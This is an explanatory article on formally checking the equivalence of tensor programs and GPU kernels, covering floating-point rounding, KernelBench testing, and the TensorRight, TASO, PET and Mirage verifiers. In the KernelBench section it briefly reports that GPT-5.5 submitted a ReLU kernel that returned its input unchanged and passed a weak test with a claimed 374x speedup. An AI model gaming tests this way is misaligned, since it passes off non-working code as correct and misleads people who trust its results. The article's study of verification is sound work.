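# Formal equivalence checking of tensor programs, GPU kernels and floating-point code

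## What it means for two numerical programs to be equal

Formal equivalence checking uses mathematical proof to establish that two programs compute the same thing on every input, whereas testing compares their results on only a few. Computer scientists have studied the problem for over half a century. One of its newest applications is machine-learning code, which engineers, compilers and language models constantly rewrite to make it faster.

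Most of that code consists of tensor programs, whose inputs and outputs are multidimensional arrays of numbers (tensors). Programmers usually draw these programs as graphs of operations. A small one might multiply two matrices, add a bias to each column and apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An engineer can write this in a few lines of PyTorch, a widely used Python library. Those lines serve as the reference, the simple program that defines what any faster version should compute. The faster version consists of one or more kernels, functions that run on a graphics processor (GPU) across many threads at once.

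When run step by step, the reference launches a separate kernel for each operation, and each kernel reads whole arrays from the GPU's main memory and writes a whole array back. Fusion puts the three operations into one kernel, so intermediate values never leave the chip. Tiling cuts the arrays into pieces small enough for the fast on-chip memory, so the kernel fetches each number fewer times. Programmers also split long sums among threads and combine the partial totals at the end, which changes the order of the additions. They lower the precision too, because 16-bit or 8-bit numbers need less memory traffic than 32-bit ones, and because tensor cores, circuits that specialize in multiplying small matrices, work much faster on short formats. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain at up to eightfold for TF32, a mode that shortens the inputs of 32-bit matrix multiplications.

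Writing fast kernels by hand is slow. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, had been in use for five years before anyone released FlashAttention, the fast kernel for its central operation. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *KernelBench* that moving the algorithm to NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs took two more years. This is why people want language models to write kernels, and want to know whether those kernels are correct.

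### Rounding

A floating-point number is a string of binary digits, the significand, multiplied by a power of two. The 32-bit format, fp32, has a 24-bit significand, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but it can represent only the even ones between 2^24 and 2^25. When an exact result falls between two representable numbers, the hardware by default picks the nearer one, or if they are equally near, the one whose last binary digit is zero.

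In fp32, adding 2^24, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 2^24. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between the fp32 numbers 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and the tie rounds to 2^24. Adding the second 1 repeats the same step. By contrast, 2^24 + (1 + 1) gives 2^24 + 2, which fp32 represents exactly.

Neither program contains a mistake. NVIDIA works through a similar case in its white paper on floating-point arithmetic and points out that any CPU or GPU would produce the same two answers.

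The size of a single rounding error depends on the format. If z is the exact result of an operation, the computed result is z(1 + e), where the absolute value of e is at most u, the unit roundoff. This holds as long as the result is neither too large for the format nor so close to zero that digits drop off. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, lists the values for the formats that current kernels use:

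| Format | Unit roundoff u | As a percentage | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 2^-24 | 0.000006% | running totals, row statistics |
| fp16 | 2^-11 | 0.05% | activations and weights |
| bf16 | 2^-8 | 0.4% | activations and weights |
| FP8 E4M3 | 2^-4 | 6.25% | inputs to matrix multiplication |
| FP8 E5M2 | 2^-3 | 12.5% | gradients |

The number of roundings matters as well as their size. GPUs have an instruction called fused multiply-add, which computes x·y + z and rounds once, where separate instructions would round twice. With x = y = 1 + 2^-23 and z = -(1 + 2^-22), the fused instruction returns the exact answer, 2^-46, and the separate ones return zero. The compiler's settings can affect which of them a program uses. Fusing whole operations can also change the answer, because a value that would have been rounded to 16 bits when stored in memory may now stay at 32 bits inside the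 chip.

Functions such as exponentials and sines are another source of difference, because math libraries generally guarantee only an error bound for them, not the nearest representable value. Tensor cores are even less well specified, since the official documentation quoted in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* doesn't define their order of accumulation or their rounding.

Some of these choices are part of a kernel's design and others are incidental. Shi separates them with a precision plan, which lists the intermediate values the program rounds and the format each is rounded to. The plan does not fix the order of sums, the tiling or the use of fused multiply-add.

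### How a GPU runs a kernel

In NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, launching a kernel starts a grid of thread blocks, often with millions of threads in total. The hardware groups the threads in a block into warps of 32, which execute the same instructions together. Each thread has private registers, the threads of a block have a small, fast shared memory, and all threads can access the large global memory. Blocks may run in any order, so one block generally cannot wait for a result from another.

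Threads in the same block often have to wait for each other. In an example from NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels*, 128 threads each copy one number into shared memory, and then thread 0 adds them up. The two steps are separated by a barrier, an instruction at which every thread stops until the whole block has arrived. Without the barrier, thread 0 could read slot 77 before thread 77 has filled it. This is a data race, in which two threads access the same memory without synchronization and at least one of them writes, so the result can depend on timing.

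Races are particularly hard to catch by testing because a faulty kernel can return the right answer on every observed run. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, mention a widely cited GPU programming tutorial that relies on implicit synchronization within a warp, which NVIDIA removed after version 9.0 of CUDA, its GPU programming platform.

The example also shows why GPU code reorders sums. Thread 0 performs its additions one after another while 127 threads sit idle. A faster kernel has 64 threads add pairs, then 32 threads add the pair sums, and so on, finishing in seven rounds. It adds the same numbers but groups them differently. Some kernels let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive, so they may return different bits on different runs with the same input.

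Compilers translate a GPU kernel several times before it runs. According to NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*, one compiler turns CUDA C++ source into PTX, a documented assembly language, and another turns PTX into machine code for a specific GPU. The device driver can do the second step as late as when the application loads, so a driver update can change the machine code of an unchanged program.

Triton, a Python-based language in which the programmer describes work on whole tiles and the compiler handles individual threads, takes more steps to compile. In a PyTorch blog post's example, a vector addition passes through three intermediate languages before it also reaches PTX and then machine code. Since January 2026, Triton code can also bypass PTX. NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* describes an early-stage compiler path that keeps the tiles intact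 and that users can select for individual kernels.

The route matters because a proof about one level applies to the levels below it only if we assume those levels are correct. PTX is the lowest level that NVIDIA documents, so it is a natural place to check a kernel. The final compiler and the chip are then part of the trust boundary, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct.

### Three meanings of "equal"

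Two programs are bitwise equivalent if they give the same bits on every valid input. They are real-number equivalent if they would give the same output on every valid input with exact arithmetic, without any rounding. They are equivalent within a bound if their outputs never differ by more than a stated amount on any valid input.

The programs (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) are equivalent over the real numbers, because addition is associative, but they are not bitwise equivalent, since they give different results in single precision for the inputs 2^24, 1, 1. A legitimate optimization usually also preserves real-number equivalence but not bitwise equivalence, because it nearly always regroups some operations. Driscoll and colleagues write that optimized kernels are "almost never bit-wise equivalent" to their references, and that a checker faithful to floating-point arithmetic would probably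 reject many aggressively optimized ones. They treat tensor entries as real numbers, as kernel developers and specialized compilers do in practice when they decide which rewrites to allow.

Checking under that convention catches many errors, such as a wrong index, a forgotten term or a missing factor, because they change the formula that a kernel computes in a way that no rearrangement can undo.

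Real-number equivalence, however, ignores precision and overflow. A kernel that rounds every intermediate value to FP8 is real-number equivalent to one that keeps them all in fp32, because exact arithmetic involves no rounding. Softmax shows the problem with overflow. It turns a list of scores into proportions by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In fp32 the exponential of 89 overflows to infinity, and dividing it by the sum, which is also infinite, gives NaN (not a number). The standard remedy is to subtract the largest score from every score first, which prevents this overflow but computes the same function over the real numbers.

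Bitwise equivalence does not imply real-number equivalence. A program that computes 1 + 2^-30 in fp32 returns the same bits as a program that just returns 1, because the sum rounds to 1, but the two programs differ in exact arithmetic.

Equivalence within a bound is the notion that deals with precision directly, and the main task is finding the bound. When 2^24, 1 and 1 are summed left to right, each of the two additions has a relative error of at most 2^-24 on a value close to 2^24. Each can therefore be off by barely more than 1, and the total by barely more than 2. The actual error is 2. If the inputs are 2^24, 1 and -2^24 instead, the left-to-right sum loses the 1 in the first addition and returns 0, while the other grouping returns the correct answer, 1. The two programs now differ by 1 rather than 2, but that difference is as large as the correct answer.

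A tolerance set as a fixed percentage of the output cannot cover a case like that. A bound that covers it must grow with the inputs. Barring overflow, the two groupings differ by at most about 4u(|a| + |b| + |c|). For the two inputs here, that allows differences of roughly 4 and 8, so the bound is rather loose.

### What it takes to prove it

Symbolic execution runs a program on variables instead of numbers. Given a, b and c, the first summing program returns the formula (a + b) + c, which describes its behavior on all inputs. An SMT solver such as Z3, which determines whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be satisfied, can then compare this formula with the other program's. The two outputs are proved equal if the solver shows that no values make them differ. No such values exist over the real numbers. When the formulas include fp32 rounding, some do, such as a = 2^24, b = 1 and c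 = 1.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, instead checks every step of a proof that a person or program supplies. This takes more labor, but it suits general statements, for instance that a rewrite is valid for tensors of any size.

No tool can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. To see why, take an arbitrary program M. Let P run M and then return 0, and let Q return 0 immediately. P and Q are equivalent exactly if M eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

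Many kernels avoid the limit because they are regular. When the tensor shapes are fixed, a loop over a row of 1,024 numbers always takes 1,024 steps. A thread may branch on its own index, for example to skip the part of a matrix above the diagonal, but a checker can resolve that branch without knowing any tensor entry. Each thread then reduces to a straight-line list of arithmetic operations and memory accesses at known addresses, which always terminates.

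Driscoll and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,770 GPU programs of all kinds. In 59.5% of them, most memory accesses depended on neither the data nor the control flow. Driscoll and colleagues expect this pattern to be more common among the matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention kernels that dominate machine learning, since programmers already specialize such kernels for particular sizes. Sorting is an exception because comparisons between data values determine what the program does next, as in a kernel that picks the k largest scores. If the shapes are fixed, the proof covers only those shapes.

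A checker is sound if it accepts only programs that are equivalent under its stated model, so a checker for real-number equivalence can accept the FP8 kernel and still be sound. A false alarm is the rejection of a correct program. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. Turing's result means that a sound checker for unrestricted programs must sometimes raise a false alarm or fail to give an answer. In the testing literature, Shi uses "sound" differently, for a test that rarely rejects a correct kernel.

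### The usual test, and KernelBench

In practice most developers prove nothing. They run the kernel and the PyTorch reference on random inputs and accept each output o if it is close enough to the reference output r:

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol · |r|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative tolerance. For fp32, PyTorch defaults to an rtol of 1.3 × 10^-6 and an atol of 10^-5. With these defaults, the two summing programs pass on 2^24, 1, 1, where the allowed difference is about 22, and fail on 2^24, 1, -2^24, where it is about 0.00001. For bf16, the default rtol is 1.6 × 10^-2. Many projects choose their own tolerances, which can hide faults or reject correct kernels.

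KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues released in February 2025, turned this kind of test into a standard benchmark for language models. It has 250 tasks, each a PyTorch reference with fixed input shapes: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations suited to fusion, and 50 complete model architectures. The language model writes a replacement in any kernel language. The replacement counts as correct if it matches the reference on five random inputs, and the main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which it is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. *The FM Agent* (2025), a later paper, reports that the original tolerance was 10^-2 and tightens it to 10^-4 for its own experiments.

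Ouyang and colleagues chose testing deliberately, citing undecidability and suggesting formal verification as future work. To justify stopping at five inputs, they tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 returned wrong values every time, and the rest crashed, failed to compile or returned the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. This is good evidence that a sixth input of the same kind adds little, but not that an input of a different kind would add little.

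Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* has since repaired tasks whose outputs hardly varied or sat below the tolerance, and added an option to draw inputs from a wider mix of distributions. In early 2025 the best models wrote a correct kernel that matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave seven newer models five attempts per task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a passing kernel for 99% of the single operations, even with three extra input distributions in the test. Zhang and colleagues had added those distributions because the standard inputs all lay between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing, and GPT-5.5 had submitted a ReLU kernel that returned its input. That kernel passed the standard test with a measured speedup of 374 times.

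## TensorRight: proving the rewrite rules of a tensor compiler

Tensor compilers do much of their optimization with rewrite rules. A rewrite rule consists of a pattern, a replacement and usually some side conditions. When part of a program's graph matches the pattern and meets the conditions, the compiler swaps in the replacement, which should compute the same tensor more efficiently. XLA, Google's compiler for programs written in JAX, TensorFlow or PyTorch, has 175 such rules in a component called the algebraic simplifier.

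One of them deals with a dynamic slice, which cuts a block out of a tensor at a position that the program may only compute at run time. If the compiler already knows the position, it can use a cheaper ordinary slice. Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, write the rule like this:

dy-slice(Y, B, L) ⇒ slice(Y, B′, E, P), if E − B′ = L, P = 1 and B′ = B

The dynamic slice takes L entries of the tensor Y, starting at index B. The ordinary slice starts at B′, stops just before E and moves P entries at a time. On a vector with B = 3 and L = 4, the left side returns entries 3, 4, 5 and 6. The right side returns the same entries if B′ = 3, E = 7 and P = 1, but only entries 3 and 5 if P = 2. If the tensor has several axes, B, L, B′, E and P each hold one number per axis, and the conditions must hold on every axis.

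Rules like this are sometimes wrong. According to a Lean project page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the 2024 testing tool PolyJuice found 84 bugs in tensor compilers, and developers confirmed 49 of them. When Arora and colleagues started, nobody had verified XLA's rules. XLA's developers relied on unit tests and, to be safe, kept some rules narrower than necessary.

### Why a few shapes are not enough

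Most of XLA's rules are meant to work for tensors of any rank (number of axes) and any size along each axis. Arora and colleagues give an example of a rule that is true only for vectors. The left side keeps the first half of each axis, and the right side keeps every second entry along each axis. Both sides then zero every entry whose indices are all at least 1.

For the vector [5, 6, 7, 8], the left side first gives [5, 6] and the right side [5, 7]. Inserting the zeros turns both into [5, 0]. The two sides agree on every vector, because only entry 0 keeps its value. In a matrix, however, the entry in row 0, column 1 also keeps its value, since its row index is 0. This entry comes from column 1 of the input on the left side and from column 2 on the right. Tests on vectors alone would therefore not reveal the mistake.

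A small array can hide a mistake in the same way. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in how XLA handled a write to a single position of an array. The compiler compared that position with a list of all positions (0, 1, 2 and so on) and wrote wherever the two matched. If the program stored the position as an 8-bit integer, the compiler stored the list in 8 bits too, so the numbers in the list repeated every 256 entries. A write to position 5 therefore also overwrote position 261, an error that could occur only in arrays with more than 261 entries.

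### TASO and PET

TensorFlow once contained 155 handwritten rewrite rules in about 53,000 lines of C++. *TASO* (Jia, Padon and colleagues, 2019) generates rules automatically. It enumerates graphs of up to four operators, runs them on the same random integer tensors and pairs those with identical outputs as candidate rules. After pruning, 743 candidates remained.

To prove the rules, Jia and colleagues wrote down 43 properties of the operators, such as the associativity of matrix multiplication, and used the SMT solver Z3 to derive each rule from them. Suppose a program multiplies A by B and also A by C. One possible rule joins B and C side by side, multiplies A by the joined matrix and splits the result. This rule follows from two of the properties: A times the joined matrix equals A×B joined to A×C, and splitting a joined matrix returns its two parts.

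Z3 proved all 743 rules in under ten minutes, but the proofs assume 43 properties that Jia and colleagues wrote by hand and checked only on tensors of up to 4×4×4×4. Even that check took about a million queries and an hour on 128 processor cores. It caught several errors in draft properties, but nobody had proved the properties for tensors of any size, as the proofs require. The logic also leaves out tensor shapes.

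*PET* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) went further and allowed rewrites that are wrong on part of the output. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image. A GPU may do this faster if the program first joins two images into one wide image, but along the seam the grid reads pixels from the neighboring image instead of the zeros that should pad the edge. PET locates the wrong entries and adds a kernel that recomputes only those.

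To locate them, PET divides the output into boxes in which every entry sums over the same range of offsets. A convolution with a 3×3 grid of weights and zeros around the image has nine boxes, namely the interior, four edges and four corners. Wang and colleagues prove that if two programs agree on all inputs at one position in a box and at its neighbor along each axis, they agree throughout the box. An output with m axes therefore requires checking m + 1 positions per box.

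At each position, PET runs both programs on random integers, calculating modulo the prime p = 2^31 − 1. If two programs with n input tensors differ there, the probability that t random tests all miss the difference is at most (n/p)^t. For a convolution, whose two inputs are the image and the weights, a single test has a less than one in a billion chance of missing it. Ordinary random testing has no such guarantee. PET has one because it considers only operators that are linear in each input, and splits programs at nonlinear operators such as ReLU. Mirage, a later optimizer, also relies on random tests in finite fields.

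PET is not strictly sound, because a wrong rewrite has a tiny chance of passing its check, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Each result also holds only for the tensor shapes in the program being optimized.

### How TensorRight covers every rank

Before TensorRight, people had to use a proof assistant to construct proofs for tensors of arbitrary shape. TensorRight automates most of that work.

The user first restates the rule in a small language whose operators closely resemble XLA's. The language's main feature is the aggregated axis, which stands for any number of ordinary axes that the rule treats alike. The slice rule needs only one aggregated axis for the whole tensor, but matrix multiplication needs several because it sums over some axes and not others. The user assigns two aggregated axes to the same rank class when they must always contain the same number of axes, as in a rule that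 adds a tensor to its own transpose.

The language has a denotational semantics, meaning that each operator has a definition as a mathematical function, independent of how a machine computes it. A tensor is a function from positions to values. The operator pad-low, for instance, adds L zeros in front of the existing entries along each axis, and its entry at position a is:

pad-low(Y, 0, L)[a] = Y[a − L] if a ≥ L on every axis, otherwise 0

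TensorRight substitutes such definitions into both sides of a rule until each side is a formula for the entry at an arbitrary position a. The formulas contain reads of the input tensors, like Y[a − L], and conditions that must hold on every axis, like a ≥ L. TensorRight counts these reads and conditions to find a rank k at which checking can stop. Each distinct condition adds 1 to k, and each input tensor with n distinct reads adds n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs of reads. The minimum value of k is 1. Arora and colleagues prove that a rule that holds at ranks 1 to k also holds at every higher rank.

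The proof works by turning a counterexample at rank k + 1 into one at rank k. If a rule fails at some position a at rank k + 1, the proof deletes one axis from the tensor, the position and all the operators' settings. The rule still fails at rank k if every condition keeps its truth value and no two different entries become the same entry.

A condition that holds on every axis still holds after the deletion, and a condition that fails on two or more axes still fails. If it fails on exactly one axis, that axis has to stay. Two reads at different positions remain distinct as long as one axis on which they differ stays. Each condition and each pair of reads therefore requires keeping at most one axis. At most k of the k + 1 axes have to stay, so there is always one to delete. Repeating the step reduces any higher-rank failure to one of rank k.

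In a tensor with three axes, the faulty rule for vectors fails at position [0, 0, 1]. Only the third axis matters to this failure. Deleting either of the first two leaves a failure at [0, 1] in a matrix, but deleting the third leaves [0, 0], where the rule's two sides agree.

If a rule has several rank classes, TensorRight computes a bound for each and checks every combination of ranks up to those bounds. Each check fixes the ranks but leaves the sizes as unknown integers with no upper limit. TensorRight represents a tensor as an uninterpreted function, constrained only to return the same value whenever it is given the same position. Whenever the left side is valid and the side conditions hold, the solver must show that the two sides have the same shape, that the right side never reads out of range and that the entries at position a are equal.

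### One rule from statement to verdict

Arora and colleagues work through a rule that merges two paddings into one:

pad-low(pad-low(Y, 0, L1), 0, L2) ⇒ pad-low(Y, 0, L1 + L2), if L1 ≥ 0 and L2 ≥ 0

Applying the definition of pad-low twice shows that the left side's entry at position a is Y[a − L1 − L2] if a ≥ L2 and a − L2 ≥ L1, and 0 otherwise. The right side's entry is also Y[a − L1 − L2] if a ≥ L1 + L2, and 0 otherwise.

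There are two distinct conditions, a ≥ L2 and a ≥ L1 + L2, since a − L2 ≥ L1 is equivalent to the second. There is only one distinct read of Y, so there are no pairs of reads. The bound is therefore 2, so Z3 has to check vectors and matrices.

For vectors, if a is at least L1 + L2, it is also at least L2, because L1 is not negative, so both sides return the same entry of Y. If a is smaller than L1 + L2, both sides return 0. For matrices, the same argument applies on each axis. Z3 finds no values that make the two sides differ, so the rule is proved for every rank and size. Checking vectors alone would have been enough here, because one condition implies the other. The computed bound is safe but not always the smallest.

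The side conditions are necessary because XLA allows negative padding, which removes entries. With L1 = −1 and L2 = 1, the left side turns [5, 6, 7] into [6, 7] and then [0, 6, 7], while the right side leaves the vector unchanged. Without the condition on L1, the solver could return this case as a counterexample.

### How many rules it proved

Arora and colleagues tried all 175 rules of the algebraic simplifier and compared TensorRight with the two earlier systems. The table gives the number of rules each system could express and, in parentheses, the number it proved.

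| Kind of rule | In XLA | TensorRight | TASO | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by entry, basic arithmetic | 56 | 46 (45) | 11 (5) | 11 (11) |
| Entry by entry, functions such as exp | 10 | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Sums and other reductions | 22 | 20 (17) | 0 (0) | 2 (0) |
| Dependent on memory layout | 29 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (2) |
| Other | 58 | 54 (52) | 3 (1) | 3 (3) |
| Total | 175 | 121 (115) | 14 (6) | 18 (16) |

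The totals understate the gap, because only TensorRight's proofs cover every rank and size. Neither TASO nor PET could express any of the 61 rules with side conditions, but TensorRight proved 34 of them. On a desktop processor, it finished 108 of its 115 proofs in under a second each, and the slowest took 23 seconds. For 110 rules, checking a single combination of ranks was enough to cover every rank.

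The largest group of rules that TensorRight cannot handle involves reshape and bitcast. Reshaping a 2×6 matrix into a 3×4 one reads the entries in order and refills the new rows, so an entry's new position depends on all the axes together, but TensorRight's method relies on treating the axes separately. Its language also lacks gather and scatter, which read and write at positions held in another tensor, and its solvers lack good support for logarithms and powers. Of the six rules it could express but not prove, three exceeded the ten-second limit per query, mainly because of division and remainders. The other three required facts about sums that TensorRight lacks.

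Sums also need human help, because the solver cannot expand a sum over an axis of unknown length. Instead, it tries to show that both sides add up the same collection of values. The user supplies a matching between the terms, and the solver checks that it is one-to-one. This worked for 13 of the 17 proved reduction rules. For the other four, the user has to finish the proof by hand, for example because one side adds extra zeros and no one-to-one matching exists.

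The tool can also make rules more useful. One XLA rule folds the padding of an image into the convolution that follows. It applies only if neither the padding nor the convolution inserts zeros between the image's entries. XLA's developers wrote in a source code comment that they chose not to consider the general case.

Arora and colleagues worked out how to remove the restriction. If the padding inserts g zeros between neighboring entries and the convolution then spaces all entries d apart, the original entries end up d(g + 1) apart. Zeros added at the edges also end up d apart. With these formulas in the replacement, TensorRight proved the rule without the restriction.

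### What the proofs leave out

TensorRight proves a version of the rule that someone has restated in TensorRight's language. The proof does not cover the C++ code that XLA uses to recognize the pattern, check the side conditions and build the replacement.

Cano and colleagues give an example in which the mathematics was right but the code applied it to the wrong number. An XLA rule uses the fact that the running totals of a constant c are c, 2c, 3c and so on. The code for the rule looked past any type conversions between the constant and the sum, and compared only the first type with the last. Given 1.75 converted to an integer and back, which should yield 1, it returned 1.75, 3.5 and so on instead of 1, 2 and so on.

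By November 2026, Cano and colleagues had resolved more than 142 bugs in XLA's compiler for TPUs, Google's AI chips. The team found the bugs by running programs and comparing results, and AI agents wrote many of the tests and fixes. A regular test suite that runs well over a million test cases per pass had missed these bugs. About 25% of them were in high-level simplifiers and rewrites, and 43% were in the lowest-level code generation, which proofs about graph rewrites cannot cover. These shares partly reflect where the team searched, since it steered the agents toward silent numerical errors. Four of TensorRight's authors also worked on this project.

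A correct rule can produce a broken program even when it is implemented correctly. Jia and colleagues describe a graph that computes A × relu(A × B). Both multiplications have A on the left, so they match the rule that joins two multiplications. But the joined multiplication would need relu(A × B) as an input, and that input depends on the joined multiplication's own output. TASO therefore checks for such cycles after every rewrite.

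TensorRight's model of arithmetic is another limit. It treats tensor entries as real numbers, unbounded integers or true/false values, so it proves floating-point programs equivalent only over the real numbers. Indices are also unbounded integers, so the 8-bit wraparound that overwrote position 261 cannot occur in the model.

Cano and colleagues also found a program whose compiled code skipped a rounding step. The program was meant to round 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, convert them back and subtract the result from the originals to obtain the rounding errors. Without the rounding, all 131,072 differences were zero, while at least 93.7% were nonzero on the reference platform. In exact arithmetic the difference is always zero, so a checker for real-number equivalence would accept the faulty code.

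Relying on TensorRight's proofs also means trusting Z3, TensorRight's own code and its handwritten definitions of XLA's operators. One criticism, from the project page on Reservoir, is that TensorRight and similar tools produce no proof that a separate program could check. Other tools already build on XLA's rewrite rules. *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (2025) takes the whole set as axioms, including the 60 or so that TensorRight has not proved.

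### Checking each compilation instead

Translation validation catches errors in the code that applies a rewrite rule, even when the rule itself is correct. A validator compares the program before and after each compilation, regardless of how the compiler produced its output, so each compilation needs a new proof.

The best-known validator, Alive2, works on LLVM, a general-purpose compiler framework that Triton also uses to generate PTX. It uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the compiled code misbehaves. According to *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), Alive2 fixes the width of every integer, unrolls loops only a set number of times and handles large functions poorly. The paper's alternative uses language models and the proof assistant Lean. For array programs, *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning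 Accelerators* (2026) cites a validator that Clément and Cohen published in 2022 for Halide, a language first designed for image processing.

Triton and many newer tensor compilers are built on MLIR, a framework that is harder to check because a program passes through several intermediate languages, called dialects, each with its own operations. *DESIL* (2025) tests for silent MLIR bugs by compiling the same program with different optimizations and comparing the outputs.

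*TorchLean* (2026) instead proves one translation step correct for all programs in a restricted language. Its theorem, checked in Lean, states that a neural network's forward computation and the graph generated from it produce the same tensor or fail for the same reason. The theorem covers only the translation to the graph, so if a CUDA kernel then performs one of the matrix multiplications, TorchLean has to assume that the kernel matches its specification.

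## Mirage and TrainVerify: checking whole computation graphs

Proofs of rewrite rules help only if an optimizer works by applying those rules. A superoptimizer instead builds many new programs and keeps the fastest correct one, so it must compare each complete candidate with the original. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a superoptimizer for GPU code. It represents a program as a graph of kernels, with nested graphs for the work of each thread block and thread. It tries combinations of up to 5 operators at the kernel level and up to 11 in each block. The search takes up to four hours per program. On six benchmarks, the resulting programs ran 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as the best existing alternative.

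One benchmark is RMSNorm followed by a matrix multiplication. RMSNorm divides each row of a matrix by the square root of the row's mean square. Compilers usually launch two kernels, because the multiplication takes the normalized rows as input. Mirage found a single kernel that multiplies the original rows, adds up their squares at the same time and divides at the end. This is valid because all entries in a row have the same divisor r, and (x₁/r)w₁ + (x₂/r)w₂ = (x₁w₁ + x₂w₂)/r. The new kernel was 1.9 times as fast as existing ones on an NVIDIA A100.

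Mirage keeps its search manageable by discarding partial graphs that cannot lead to the right formula. This filter ignores which entries of a tensor an operation uses, so it does not distinguish summing the rows of a square matrix from summing its columns. A separate equivalence test has to catch the incorrect graphs that pass the filter.

### Testing an identity with random numbers

When two programs are tested on random floating-point inputs, rounding can give equivalent programs different outputs or hide a real difference between programs. Mirage avoids rounding by using whole numbers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. These p remainders form a finite field, in which the usual laws of arithmetic hold exactly.

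The underlying method is polynomial identity testing, which checks whether two polynomials are identical by evaluating their difference at a random point over a field of p elements. If the result is not zero, the polynomials differ. If it is zero, they are probably identical, because by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma a nonzero polynomial of degree d is zero at a random point with probability at most d/p. With one variable, the lemma holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots.

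Suppose an optimizer replaces a² + 2ab + b² with a² + b², and we test the replacement modulo 227, the prime that Mirage uses, with the randomly drawn values a = 100 and b = 150. Modulo 227, a² is 12, 2ab is 36 and b² is 27. The original gives 75 and the replacement gives 39, which exposes the mistake. The correct replacement, (a + b)², gives 23² = 529, which is also 75 modulo 227.

The difference between the original and the faulty version is 2ab, a polynomial of degree 2. It is zero modulo 227 only if a or b is zero, which is true of 453 of the 51,529 possible pairs, or 0.879%. The lemma's bound is 2/227, or 0.881%. The chance that three independent tests all miss the mistake is less than one in a million.

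### Division and exponentials

PET used this method for operators that are linear in each input. Mirage extends it to division and exponentials, which are used in normalization and attention. Division is straightforward because every nonzero remainder has an inverse. For example, dividing by 2 modulo 227 means multiplying by 114, since 2 × 114 = 228, which leaves a remainder of 1.

Exponentials are harder, because a finite field has no number e. Li and Wu (2025) worked out the theory for Mirage in *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates*. They replace e with a random number ω from the field, which must obey the same law as e, that e^x · e^y = e^(x+y).

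An example with p = 7 and ω = 2 shows the difficulty. The powers of 2 modulo 7 are 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, repeating every three steps. For x = 4 and y = 5, the product 2⁴ · 2⁵ is 1 modulo 7. If the program also reduces the exponent 4 + 5 = 9 modulo 7, it gets 2² = 4, which is wrong. The exponent has to be reduced modulo 3, the length of the cycle, which gives 2⁰ = 1.

Exponents therefore need their own prime q, which must divide p − 1. Mirage uses q = 113, which divides p − 1 = 226, and draws ω from the numbers whose q-th power is 1 modulo p. It stores every value twice, once modulo p and once modulo q. An exponential uses the copy modulo q and produces a result only modulo p, so the program cannot take another exponential of that result.

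The test by Wu and colleagues covers what they call LAX programs. These may contain operators that are linear in each input, such as matrix multiplication and convolution, as well as division and at most one exponential on any path from input to output. A softmax qualifies, but two softmaxes in a row do not.

ReLU is excluded too, because it depends on whether a number is negative, and remainders don't show this. Modulo 227, for example, 226 and −1 are the same number. Maximum is excluded for the same reason, and so is the standard softmax, which first subtracts the largest score. The definition of LAX does not include square roots either, although RMSNorm contains one. For programs outside LAX, Wu and colleagues built a second verifier that, like TASO's, relies on user-written properties of the operators.

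### What Mirage's theorem guarantees

The test never rejects equivalent LAX programs. For programs that differ, Wu and colleagues prove that a single test misses the difference with probability at most about 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of distinct exponential terms in the difference between the programs. Repeating the test makes the probability of a miss as small as desired. With ten terms, this bound is about 90% for a single test and falls to one in a million after about 130 repetitions.

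The bound is this weak because of the exponents. Once the test has drawn the inputs, the difference is a sum of k terms of the form β·ω^α, where α can be as large as q − 1. This sum is a polynomial in ω whose degree is so high that the Schwartz–Zippel bound is close to 1.

Li and Wu lower the degree by writing ω as gⁱ, which multiplies every exponent by i modulo q. They show that some i brings all k exponents down to at most (1 − 1/k)q. A polynomial of that degree has at most that many roots, so at least 1/k of the choices for ω reveal the difference. They conjecture that the true fraction stays above some fixed constant even when k is large.

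Mirage's test, like PET's, can accept a wrong program. Driscoll and colleagues, whose checker Volta compares formulas exactly, are therefore right, strictly speaking, to object that the test "lacks provable soundness". But Mirage's theorem provides an error bound, which users can make as small as they like by repeating the test with large enough primes.

The objection is stronger against Mirage's actual implementation, which runs the test only once and uses small primes so that it runs quickly on a GPU. The theorem requires d·k⁴ to be less than q. With q = 113, any expression with four or more exponential terms violates this condition, including a softmax over four scores.

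Li and Wu give a separate bound that also covers sums of exponentials in a denominator, as in softmax. Under this bound, the probability of a miss is at most 8dk⁴/q + q^(−1/(k²−1)). For q = 113, this exceeds 1 for all k ≥ 2, so the single test has no proven error bound for attention.

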